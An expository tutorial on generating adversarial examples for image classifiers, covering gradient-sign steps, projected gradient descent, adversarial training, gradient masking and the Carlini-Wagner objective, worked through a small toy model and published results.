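# Two ways to generate adversarial examples: moving an input along a chosen direction, and learning a mapping from clean to adversarial inputs

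## What an adversarial example generator does, and the two ways to build one

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An adversarial example generator is any program that makes such inputs, and most of the literature calls it an attack. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, shows a picture of a bird that VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, labels "robin" with 98.23 per cent confidence. After each pixel is changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice, the same classifier gives a wrong label.

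Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early instances to 1988 and to 2004 work on linear spam filters. The name came with the first reports on deep networks, by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. Criminals may not need mathematics to make adversarial examples. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The people who made these had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

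Researchers more regularly use generators to measure how large a change a model can withstand. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes two ways to find that limit. One is to try to prove that no change below some size causes an error, which is hard. The other is to run an attack and see how small a change causes an error. An attack gives only an upper bound on the limit, so a weak attack makes a fragile model seem robust.

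### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. For a greyscale image each number is the brightness of one pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network first computes a score for every class, the logit, written z. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one:

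p_k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

The label is the class with the highest probability. Since the exponential function preserves order, that is also the class with the highest logit. (Usage varies a little: Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, call the probabilities logits and the scores "prelogits". Most authors follow the convention here.)

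A toy model with two input features, x1 and x2, and three classes, A, B and C, is enough to show how the attacks work. Its logits are

z_A = 0

z_B = 0.5 x1 − 1

z_C = 4 x2 − 4

Suppose that the input is (0, 0) and that its correct label is A.

| Class | Logit at (0, 0) | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | 0.721 |
| B | −1 | 0.368 | 0.265 |
| C | −4 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

The model answers A, so (0, 0) is a clean input: an unaltered input that the model classifies correctly.

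To train a model, or to attack one, it helps to have a number for how wrong the answer is. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single correct label y is

L(x, y) = −ln p_y

The loss is zero when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. At (0, 0) it is −ln 0.721, or 0.327.

During training an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on given inputs. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input. The attacker therefore wants the input gradient: how fast the loss, or a logit, changes as each component of the input changes, with the weights fixed. In the toy model the input gradient of z_B is (0.5, 0) and that of z_C is (0, 4), and one can read both off the formulas. The gradient of the loss takes one more step. By the chain rule it is the average of the logits' gradients,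 weighted by the probabilities, minus the gradient of the correct class's logit. Here z_A is constant, so what remains is

0.265 × (0.5, 0) + 0.013 × (0, 4) = (0.133, 0.053)

This predicts that raising x1 by 0.1 will add about 0.0133 to the loss. The exact increase is 0.0135. The prediction is slightly off because the gradient gives the exact slope only at the original input, and it becomes a less accurate guide the further an attack moves the input.

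The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's top two classes tie. A and B tie where 0.5 x1 − 1 = 0, which is the line x1 = 2. A and C tie where 4 x2 − 4 = 0, which is the line x2 = 1. The model predicts A for every input to the left of the first line and below the second. The lines meet at (2, 1), where the boundary between B and C starts and runs away from A's region.

So B is two units from the clean input and C is one, although B is the most likely wrong class, with about twenty times the probability of C. The distance to a class depends on how far its logit is below A's and how quickly that gap closes as the input moves. B's logit is only 1 below A's, but the gap closes by just half a point per unit of x1, whereas C's is 4 below and the gap closes by four points per unit of x2.

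### Measuring a perturbation

The perturbation, written δ, is the difference between the adversarial example x' and the clean input x. To say that it is small one needs a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one size. Two norms dominate:

- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single component, whatever happens to the others.

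The perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L-infinity norm of 0.4. The two norms differ little in two dimensions, but they can differ greatly on images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Changing each by 4/255 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.016 and an L2 norm of about 6.1. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms, so it is a much smaller change than the first when measured by L2, but more than sixty times larger when measured by L-infinity.

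The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation that a test allows, and it is meaningful only when the norm is specified. In the toy model, though, B is at distance 2 and C at distance 1 in both norms, because each boundary runs parallel to an axis.

A budget is only a rough substitute for the requirement that a person notice no change. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large perturbation in either norm, even though the picture looks the same. Carlini and Wagner, who also use the L0 norm (the number of altered pixels), concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. Researchers keep using these norms because they are easy to compute and make results from different laboratories comparable.

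### The attacker's two problems

With a budget in hand, the attacker can ask for the worst that it allows:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) centres its account on this problem and treats several earlier attacks as attempts to solve it. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) calls it the "maximum loss attack".

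The formula's objective is a high loss, although the attacker wants a wrong label, because the label does not provide a useful gradient. The label stays constant as the input moves and then jumps at the boundary, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The loss changes smoothly, so its gradient can show which way to move the input. However, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that raising the loss by a given amount does not guarantee an error. With three classes, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means the correct class has more than half the probability, so the classifier predicts it. A loss above ln 3 (about 1.10) means the correct class has less than a third, so the classifier predicts another class. Between these values, the prediction depends on how the other two classes split the remaining probability. With a thousand classes,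 this uncertain range extends from 0.69 to 6.9.

The other problem drops the budget and asks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) start from this definition in *DeepFool*. They call the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's output its robustness at x. For the toy model at (0, 0), the robustness is 1, the distance to the boundary with C. (Strictly, the attacker has to move slightly more than 1, because A and C tie on the boundary itself.) The fixed-budget problem is therefore not worth attempting with a budget below 1, in either norm, because no attack that small can make this model err on this input.

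Both problems so far are untargeted, so any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack seeks a particular wrong answer t. In the fixed-budget version, the attacker then minimises L(x + δ, t), and in the smallest-perturbation version, the constraint becomes label(x + δ) = t. A targeted attack generally needs a larger perturbation. In the toy model, reaching B takes a perturbation of 2, while reaching any wrong class takes only 1. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running the targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the closest result.

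In practice, many attacks combine the two problems. Wei and colleagues write a general objective in which a weight β, between 0 and 1, multiplies the size of the perturbation and 1 − β multiplies a measure of how far the attack is from its goal. Setting β to 1 leaves only the size term, while setting it to 0 removes that term, so nothing keeps the perturbation small and a person may well notice the change.

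### What the attacker can get at

How one solves these problems depends on access to the model under attack.

- White-box access gives the attacker the architecture and weights, and with them exact input gradients; for the toy model, that means the three logit formulas.
- Score-only access lets the attacker submit inputs and read back the logits or probabilities, such as 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013, but nothing about the workings that produced them.
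- Label-only access returns just the final answer to each query, here "A".
- Transfer access means attacking a surrogate model, one that the attacker can inspect, and hoping that the resulting adversarial example also works on the real target.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that label-only attacks deserve attention because deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. An attacker who can see the scores can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change, but the label stays the same until the input crosses a decision boundary.

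Sources differ on how many queries this takes. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per success, whereas *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports up to tens of thousands for label-only attacks. The figures probably differ partly because NIST is describing the better recent methods and the later paper is describing label-only attacks as a class. The queries for one attack tend to be very similar to each other, and a defender can look for that similarity.

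### Two families of generator

The problems above leave open when the work of solving them takes place, and the two families of generator differ on exactly this.

A direction method takes one clean input and moves it, usually in steps, until it has an answer for that input:

x' = x + δ(x), where the attack computes δ(x) afresh for this x

A learned generator is a neural network g. Someone trains it beforehand on many inputs, and afterwards it turns any clean input into an adversarial example in one forward pass, that is, a single run of the network from input to output:

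x' = g(x), with the weights of g already fixed

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, presented learning a mapping as a departure from earlier attacks, which had either computed gradients with respect to an image's pixels or run an optimiser on those pixels. They compared this change to one in artistic style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a given artist. The first neural method ran a slow optimisation for every photograph. A later one trained a network to imitate the result, so each new photograph needed only one pass through the network.

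It would be a mistake to look for the difference in the plus sign. One can always subtract x from g(x) and call the remainder a perturbation, and some learned generators output the perturbation directly. Guo and colleagues, who draw much the same two-way division, write every attack in both families as x + δ. What separates the families is the thing that the attacker optimises. For an untargeted attack within a budget the contrast is this:

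- Direction method: for each x, search for the δ that gives the highest L(x + δ, y).
- Learned generator: once, search for the weights of g that give the highest average of L(g(x), y) over a training set.

A direction method needs the target model, or a surrogate for it, every time it runs, whereas a learned generator needs one only during training. But the generator must use the same weights for every input, so the perturbation it produces for a particular input may be worse than the best one available. The difference between the two is called the amortisation gap, and it is never negative. A learned generator can still outperform a direction method on a given input, because the direction method may not find the best perturbation either.

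Some papers classify attacks differently. *OTI* (2026), for example, puts query-based attacks in a separate group from gradient-based and generation-based ones. Most query-based attacks still compute a new perturbation for each input, so in that respect they are direction methods that work with less information about the model.

Direction methods also differ in how they choose the direction. Some increase the loss on the correct class and accept any wrong answer. Others decrease the loss on a wrong class that the attacker has picked in advance. A third group tries to reach the decision boundary with as small a change as possible. From (0, 0) in the toy model, these aims can lead in different directions, because the loss rises fastest mainly along x1, towards B, while the nearest boundary lies along x2.

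## Raising the loss on the correct class: the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that a single step in the direction indicated by the input gradient is often enough to cause an error. Their fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation per input. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the usual white-box test, repeats the step many times.

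### The best step when the loss is linear

Goodfellow and colleagues simplify the fixed-budget problem by replacing the loss with its linear approximation at the clean input. If g is the input gradient of the loss there, then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g_1 δ_1 + g_2 δ_2 + ... + g_n δ_n

Under an L-infinity budget each δ_i can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximise each product separately. The best choice is δ_i = ε where g_i is positive and δ_i = −ε where it is negative:

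x' = x + ε sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the g_i. Every component with a nonzero gradient changes by the full ε, however small that gradient is. An L2 budget instead limits the overall length of the perturbation, and the best step points along the gradient: x' = x + ε g/‖g‖. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists this version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

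In the toy model, the gradient at (0, 0) is (0.133, 0.053). Both signs are positive, so the sign step goes to (ε, ε). It reaches C once ε exceeds 1, and no attack under an L-infinity budget could do better. The linear approximation is poor at this distance. It predicts that the loss rises by 0.186 between the clean input and (1, 1), but the loss actually rises by 0.631.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain why tiny changes work. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sign step changes the output by εmn, which grows with n even though the L-infinity norm of the perturbation does not. For an image of 150,528 numbers, an ε of 4/255 and an average weight magnitude of 0.001, the change is about 2.4. Random noise of the same size changes the output much less because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues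 argued that neural networks share this weakness because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the method gives exactly the worst perturbation in the budget. One such model, which separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent errors, made 99 per cent errors after a sign step of 0.25. Deeper networks did little better:

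| Data and model | Budget (L-infinity) | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), shallow softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These budgets are large by later standards. The paper's justification for 0.25 is that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed pixels, so it is not a tenth of the brightness range.

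A sixteenfold increase in the budget makes very little difference to a single-step attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* gives error rates of 63 to 69 per cent for budgets from 2 to 32 levels of brightness out of 255. This is probably because a long step goes beyond the region where the gradient is a good guide. Wei and colleagues add that a one-step attack may use more perturbation than it needs, because it does not test how much is enough.

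### Small steps, projection and momentum

The natural remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again and repeat. *Evaluation of Momentum Diverse Input Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method* (2018) credits the first iterated version to Kurakin and colleagues. PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, works as follows for an L-infinity budget:

1. Pick a random starting point x_0 within the budget around the clean input x.
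2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point x_t.
3. Move every component by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget: if any component is now more than ε from its clean value, set it to the nearest allowed value. Also keep every pixel between 0 and 1.
5. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out. Optionally, start again from a new random point and keep the best result.

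In symbols, with Π for the projection, steps 2 to 4 are

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α sign(g(x_t)))

Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 0.50, the budget is 0.03, and the pixel has already moved to 0.525. A step of 0.01 takes it to 0.535, and the projection sets it back to 0.53. For an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that an attack taking T steps of size ε/T from the clean input needs no projection, because it can never leave the budget. PGD needs projection because it starts at a random point and allows longer steps. On CIFAR-10, for instance, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. Those steps can move a pixel by up to 14/255, nearly the full 16/255 width of the allowed range, so the attack can recover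 from a bad starting point.

Recomputing the gradient can also make an attack erratic, since it follows whatever direction is locally steepest. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) proposes keeping a running total of past gradients and stepping in the direction of the total's sign:

v_{t+1} = μ v_t + g(x_t)/‖g(x_t)‖₁

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α sign(v_{t+1}))

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, and dividing by it gives gradients of different sizes the same weight. μ sets how much of the past gradients to keep, and μ = 0 gives plain iteration. Suppose μ is 1 and the first two gradients, after division, are (0.8, 0.2) and (−0.7, 0.3). Plain iteration moves the input's first component up and then back down. With momentum, the total after the second gradient is (0.1, 0.5), so both components of the input keep rising.

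The paper's purpose was to improve transfer as well as strengthen the white-box attack, and researchers still build on it to improve transfer. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* that momentum attacks tend to end on sharp peaks of the surrogate's loss, which other models may not share. Their method averages gradients from several nearby points before each step, using each sampled gradient to choose the next point.

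### Why iterating changes the class and the distance

The toy model shows what recomputing the gradient can do. Consider the L2 version, where each step follows the gradient itself. One straight step from (0, 0) along (0.133, 0.053) crosses into B at (2, 0.80), a distance of 2.15. Taking very small steps along the same gradient, and recomputing it each time, gives a curved path:

| Point on the path | Probability of B | Probability of C | Gradient of the loss |
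|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.265 | 0.013 | (0.133, 0.053) |
| (0.44, 0.25) | 0.304 | 0.033 | (0.152, 0.132) |
| (0.63, 0.50) | 0.308 | 0.083 | (0.154, 0.330) |
| (0.74, 1.00) | 0.210 | 0.395 | (0.105, 1.580) |

The path crosses into C at about (0.74, 1), which is 1.24 from the clean input. A single step of that length would have landed at (1.15, 0.46), where the model still predicts A.

The change comes from the class probabilities that weight the gradient. The loss gradient is 0.5 times the probability of B along x1, and 4 times the probability of C along x2. At the clean input, C has so little probability that its steeper logit adds little to the gradient. The first steps raise x2 slightly, which multiplies the odds of C against A and tilts the next gradient further towards x2. The single step uses the weights from the clean input all the way to the boundary.

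Even 1.24 is more than the true minimum of 1, because the path first went towards B. Projection can remove most of the excess. With an L2 budget of 1.1, the path reaches the edge of the allowed region near (0.72, 0.83), before it gets to C. Further steps still push mainly along x2, and each projection shortens the perturbation back to 1.1, so the point slides along the edge and enters C at about (0.46, 1).

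Repeated sign steps, by contrast, run along the diagonal from the clean input to (ε, ε), because both components of the gradient stay positive. One large sign step lands at the same point. Iterating a sign attack changes its final point only if some component of the gradient changes sign along the way. This does happen in deep networks. Mądry and colleagues found that as the budget grew, perturbations aligned less with the initial gradient, and some pointed partly against it.

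### Training a model on its own adversarial examples

Defenders can also use a fast attack to generate training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST, giving equal weight to clean inputs and newly generated one-step adversarial examples. The network's error rate on such adversarial examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size, as a control, left the error rate at 86.2 per cent or more.

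The trouble is that a model can learn to resist the one-step attack and little else. Mądry and colleagues report that, at large budgets, networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. Their own adversarial training uses PGD inside the training loop:

minimise over the weights: the average over (x, y) of [the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

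For each batch of training inputs, the algorithm first runs PGD against the current weights to approximate the inner maximum. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial examples. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the second step lowers the inner maximum if the first step found it. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but in the experiments the adversarial loss fell steadily. The network also had to be large enough, because small networks trained this way gave every input the same label.

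Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. These are the results that Mądry and colleagues give for their trained models:

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One sign step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

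By comparison, the MNIST network trained only on clean inputs was just 6.4 per cent accurate after one step of the fast gradient sign method. Measured robustness also depends on the attack, and the one-step result alone would overestimate the CIFAR-10 model's robustness by at least ten percentage points. Training for robustness also lowered accuracy on clean inputs, which was 95.2 per cent for the same CIFAR-10 architecture under ordinary training.

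Later attacks have lowered these numbers only slightly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested the published models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and measured accuracy of 88.50 per cent on MNIST and 44.04 per cent on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model at 0.00 per cent under the same test.

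CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has remained the main benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 defended models on the benchmark's leaderboard, none newer than 2024, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44 per cent. The best model classifies 75.28 per cent of test images correctly under attack and 93.6 per cent without an attack, while the best undefended model gets 99.5 per cent of clean images right. The attacks also remain in use. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defence with one sign step and with PGD of 20 and 100 steps.

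Training with one-step attacks takes much less computation than running PGD on every batch, and it has improved. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a one-step variant that adds random noise with training on ten-step PGD, using CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, robust accuracy is 22.68 per cent with the one-step variant and 23.78 per cent with PGD. At 32/255, it falls to zero with the one-step variant and 4.13 per cent with PGD.

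### When the model is too confident

PGD can fail even when adversarial examples lie within the budget. One cause, as Croce and Hein explain, is the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient weights each wrong class's logit by that class's probability, and the correct class's logit by 1 − p_y. When the model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, all these weights are close to zero, and limited numerical precision can round them to exactly zero. Multiplying all the toy model's logits by 200, for example, leaves every label and boundary unchanged but lowers the probability of B at (0, 0) to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point.

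Croce and Hein found this in a published defence for CIFAR-10 that had 81.30 per cent accuracy on clean inputs. Almost every component of the cross-entropy loss's gradient was zero, and an attack using that loss lowered the accuracy only to 79.67 per cent, which made the defence look very robust. An attack with a different loss lowered it to 41.16 per cent.

A tester can look for this problem by counting the zeros in the gradient, and can often cure it by dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss. The other cure is a loss that uses logits directly, such as the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival. Croce and Hein divide that margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

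DLR loss = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change it. In the toy model, its value at (0, 0) is −1/4 with or without the factor of 200.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences make the gradient useless by design, often without their authors intending it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference, ICLR 2018, and concluded that seven depended on this effect. They broke six completely and one partially. Mądry-style training was one of the two exceptions, and it kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The authors distinguish three causes and give a remedy for each:

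| What the defence does | What happens to the gradient | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Applies an operation with no usable derivative, for example to clean up the image | It is missing or wrong | Run the operation as normal, but use a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient |
| Changes the input or the network at random | It differs from one run to the next | Average the gradient over many random draws |
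| Feeds the input through a long loop of computations | It shrinks to nothing or explodes | Rewrite the input in terms of other variables, so that the attack can bypass the loop |

The first remedy works because the gradient only has to be roughly right. If an operation returns something close to its input, an attacker can compute the gradient as though the operation were absent, and the errors tend to average out over many steps.

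Test results can show that a defence is hiding its gradients. Without hidden gradients, iterated attacks should beat one-step attacks, and white-box attacks should beat black-box ones because the attacker has access to the model. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that PGD misses. Success should rise with the budget and reach 100 per cent when the budget is unlimited. Mądry and colleagues used the last point against a paper that claimed 70 per cent accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.7, since any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey.

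One-step adversarial training can fail the black-box check. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, describes models trained this way that resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones. Adding a small random step before computing the gradient exposed the weakness. Croce and Hein report a later case, a CIFAR-10 defence with a claimed accuracy under attack of 52.4 per cent. The gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 39.99 per cent, but a random search that used only the model's scores reduced it to 20.44 per cent. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, screens a model for such discrepancies before the main attacks begin.

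### Poor local maxima

Even with an accurate gradient, PGD can stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the input raises the loss, although the loss may be higher elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

Mądry and colleagues thought this was a minor problem. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. The maxima lay far apart, with angles of nearly 90 degrees between the perturbations, so repeated attempts on one input give diverse results. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, though they granted that isolated ones might exist. Restarts can still matter, since in their own MNIST results with 40-step PGD, using twenty starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2 to 90.4 per cent.

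The toy model has no such trap under the cross-entropy loss, which rises with both x1 and x2 everywhere, but the DLR loss creates one. With an L-infinity budget of 1.5, the attack can reach C but not B. At (0, 0), C has the third-highest logit, and lowering it widens the gap in the denominator, which raises the DLR loss. Small steps therefore lead to (1.5, −1.5), where the model still predicts A. The attack succeeds only from starting points where C already ranks above B. These are a quarter of the allowed region, so one random start fails three times in four, and ten independent starts all fail about one time in eighteen.

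Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size stops improving after a few iterations. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget and checks progress at set intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. Across 43 defended models, the most reliable fixed-step version with the cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.84 per cent. Adapting the step lowered this to 54.00, while switching to the DLR loss instead lowered it to 50.47. Making both changes lowered it to 48.53, so the loss mattered more than the step size on these models.

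Croce and Hein compared a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, with the untargeted form run from five random starts. The targeted form was the stronger attack in 35 of 36 cases across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

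## Lowering the loss on a chosen wrong class: least-likely-class steps and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Two changes turn the sign step into a targeted attack. The attacker puts the wrong label into the loss, and subtracts the gradient's sign instead of adding it:

Untargeted: x' = x + ε sign(gradient of L(x, y))

Targeted: x' = x − ε sign(gradient of L(x, t))

Here y is the correct label and t is the target. Since L(x, t) is −ln p_t, lowering it raises the target's probability. With two classes, the formulas describe the same move, because any probability one class loses goes to the other. With more classes, the attacker has to choose which wrong class to make more probable.

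The toy model shows how much the choice can matter. The gradient of the loss on a target is the average of the logits' gradients, (0.133, 0.053), minus the gradient of the target's own logit. That gives (−0.367, 0.053) for B and (0.133, −3.947) for C, and an L2 attack moves the opposite way. The table shows where a straight line from (0, 0) leaves A's region:

| Aim | Direction (length 1) | Crosses the boundary at | Distance |
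|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on A | (0.929, 0.370) | (2, 0.80) | 2.15 |
| Lower the loss on B | (0.990, −0.142) | (2, −0.29) | 2.02 |
| Lower the loss on C | (−0.034, 0.999) | (−0.03, 1) | 1.00 |

Aiming at C costs half as much as aiming at B. It also costs less than half as much as the single untargeted step.

### The optimisation attack of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were already using the wrong label. They wanted the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen answer, with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

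minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t)

The constant c sets the price of distance. If c is too large, the best answer is to stay near the clean input and keep its label. If it is too small, the perturbation grows more than it needs to. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem for a series of values of c, using L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. (Their paper asks for the smallest c that works. With c multiplying the distance, the closest adversarial example should come from the largest.)

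They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but still left about half of them correctly classified.

These closest adversarial examples did not transfer reliably. Between two MNIST networks that differed only in layer width, the transfer rate was 6.6 per cent in one direction and 20.3 per cent in the other. The attack was also slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that the computation it required had made it impractical to train models on the examples it produced.

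### Steps towards the least likely class

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, combined the wrong-label loss with cheap sign steps. As the target they took y_LL, the class with the lowest probability at the clean input:

x_{i+1} = Π(x_i − α sign(gradient of L(x_i, y_LL)))

They wanted the attack to cause more interesting mistakes. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an attack that only raises the loss on the correct class may make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the correct one, so this attack can make the classifier label a dog as an aeroplane. Each step changed a pixel by one brightness level out of 255, and the attack ran for 20 steps when the total change to each pixel was limited to 16 levels.

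In the toy model, C is the least likely class, and one sign step with ε = 1 reaches it at (−1, 1). C is also the nearest class, which is not typical of the least likely class.

A later paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), compared this method with attacks that raise the loss on the correct label. The table gives results for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, at a budget of 16/255. The last column gives the share of images fooling the source model that also fooled a second Inception v3 trained from a different random start.

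| Attack | Error rate on the source model | Transfer to the second model |
|---|---|---|
| One sign step, correct label | 65% | 56% |
| Iterated sign steps, correct label | 78% | 46% |
| Iterated sign steps, least likely class | 100% | 13% |

Both columns include any wrong answer, so even the 13 per cent may not have received the intended label. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks overfit to the source model's weights, but they did not test this.

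### Label leaking

The same paper gives a second reason for avoiding the correct label, which is that an attack using it can raise a model's accuracy instead of lowering it. The researchers trained an Inception v3 model on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method and tested it on new ones from the same method. The model classified between 86.2 and 88.7 per cent of them correctly, depending on the budget, but only 76.6 per cent of the unaltered images.

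Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a single step computed from the correct label leaves a simple, predictable pattern in the image, and that a model trained on enough of these patterns can learn to infer the label from them. They call this label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the correct label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

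When the researchers instead trained and tested with one step towards the least likely class, accuracy was 72.0 to 73.4 per cent under attack and, as expected, higher on unaltered images, at 77.3 per cent. Leaking also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their output varies more. For one-step tests, the researchers recommended replacing the correct label with the model's prediction, or using a method that does not need the correct label.

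No one had noticed leaking earlier because it was rare on MNIST. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

Training on one-step examples still gave little protection against iterated attacks, even when the steps did not use the correct label. A model trained on least-likely-class steps kept 73.9 per cent accuracy against single steps of size 16/255, but only 1.5 per cent against the iterated version.

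### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner returned to the 2013 problem and replaced cross-entropy with a loss on the logits. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x') = max( [highest logit other than z_t] − z_t , −κ )

It has four parts:

- ‖δ‖² is the squared L2 distance from the clean input, which takes the place of a fixed budget.
- The difference inside f is the logit margin, the lead of the target's strongest rival. It is positive while the model still prefers another class and reaches zero at the decision boundary.
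- The constant c sets how much a unit of margin is worth in distance. It multiplies f here, so a larger c pushes harder towards the target, the reverse of its effect in the 2013 formula.
- The confidence parameter κ (kappa) sets how far past the boundary to go. With κ = 0, the margin term stops pushing as soon as the target draws level. With a larger κ it keeps pushing until the target leads by κ.

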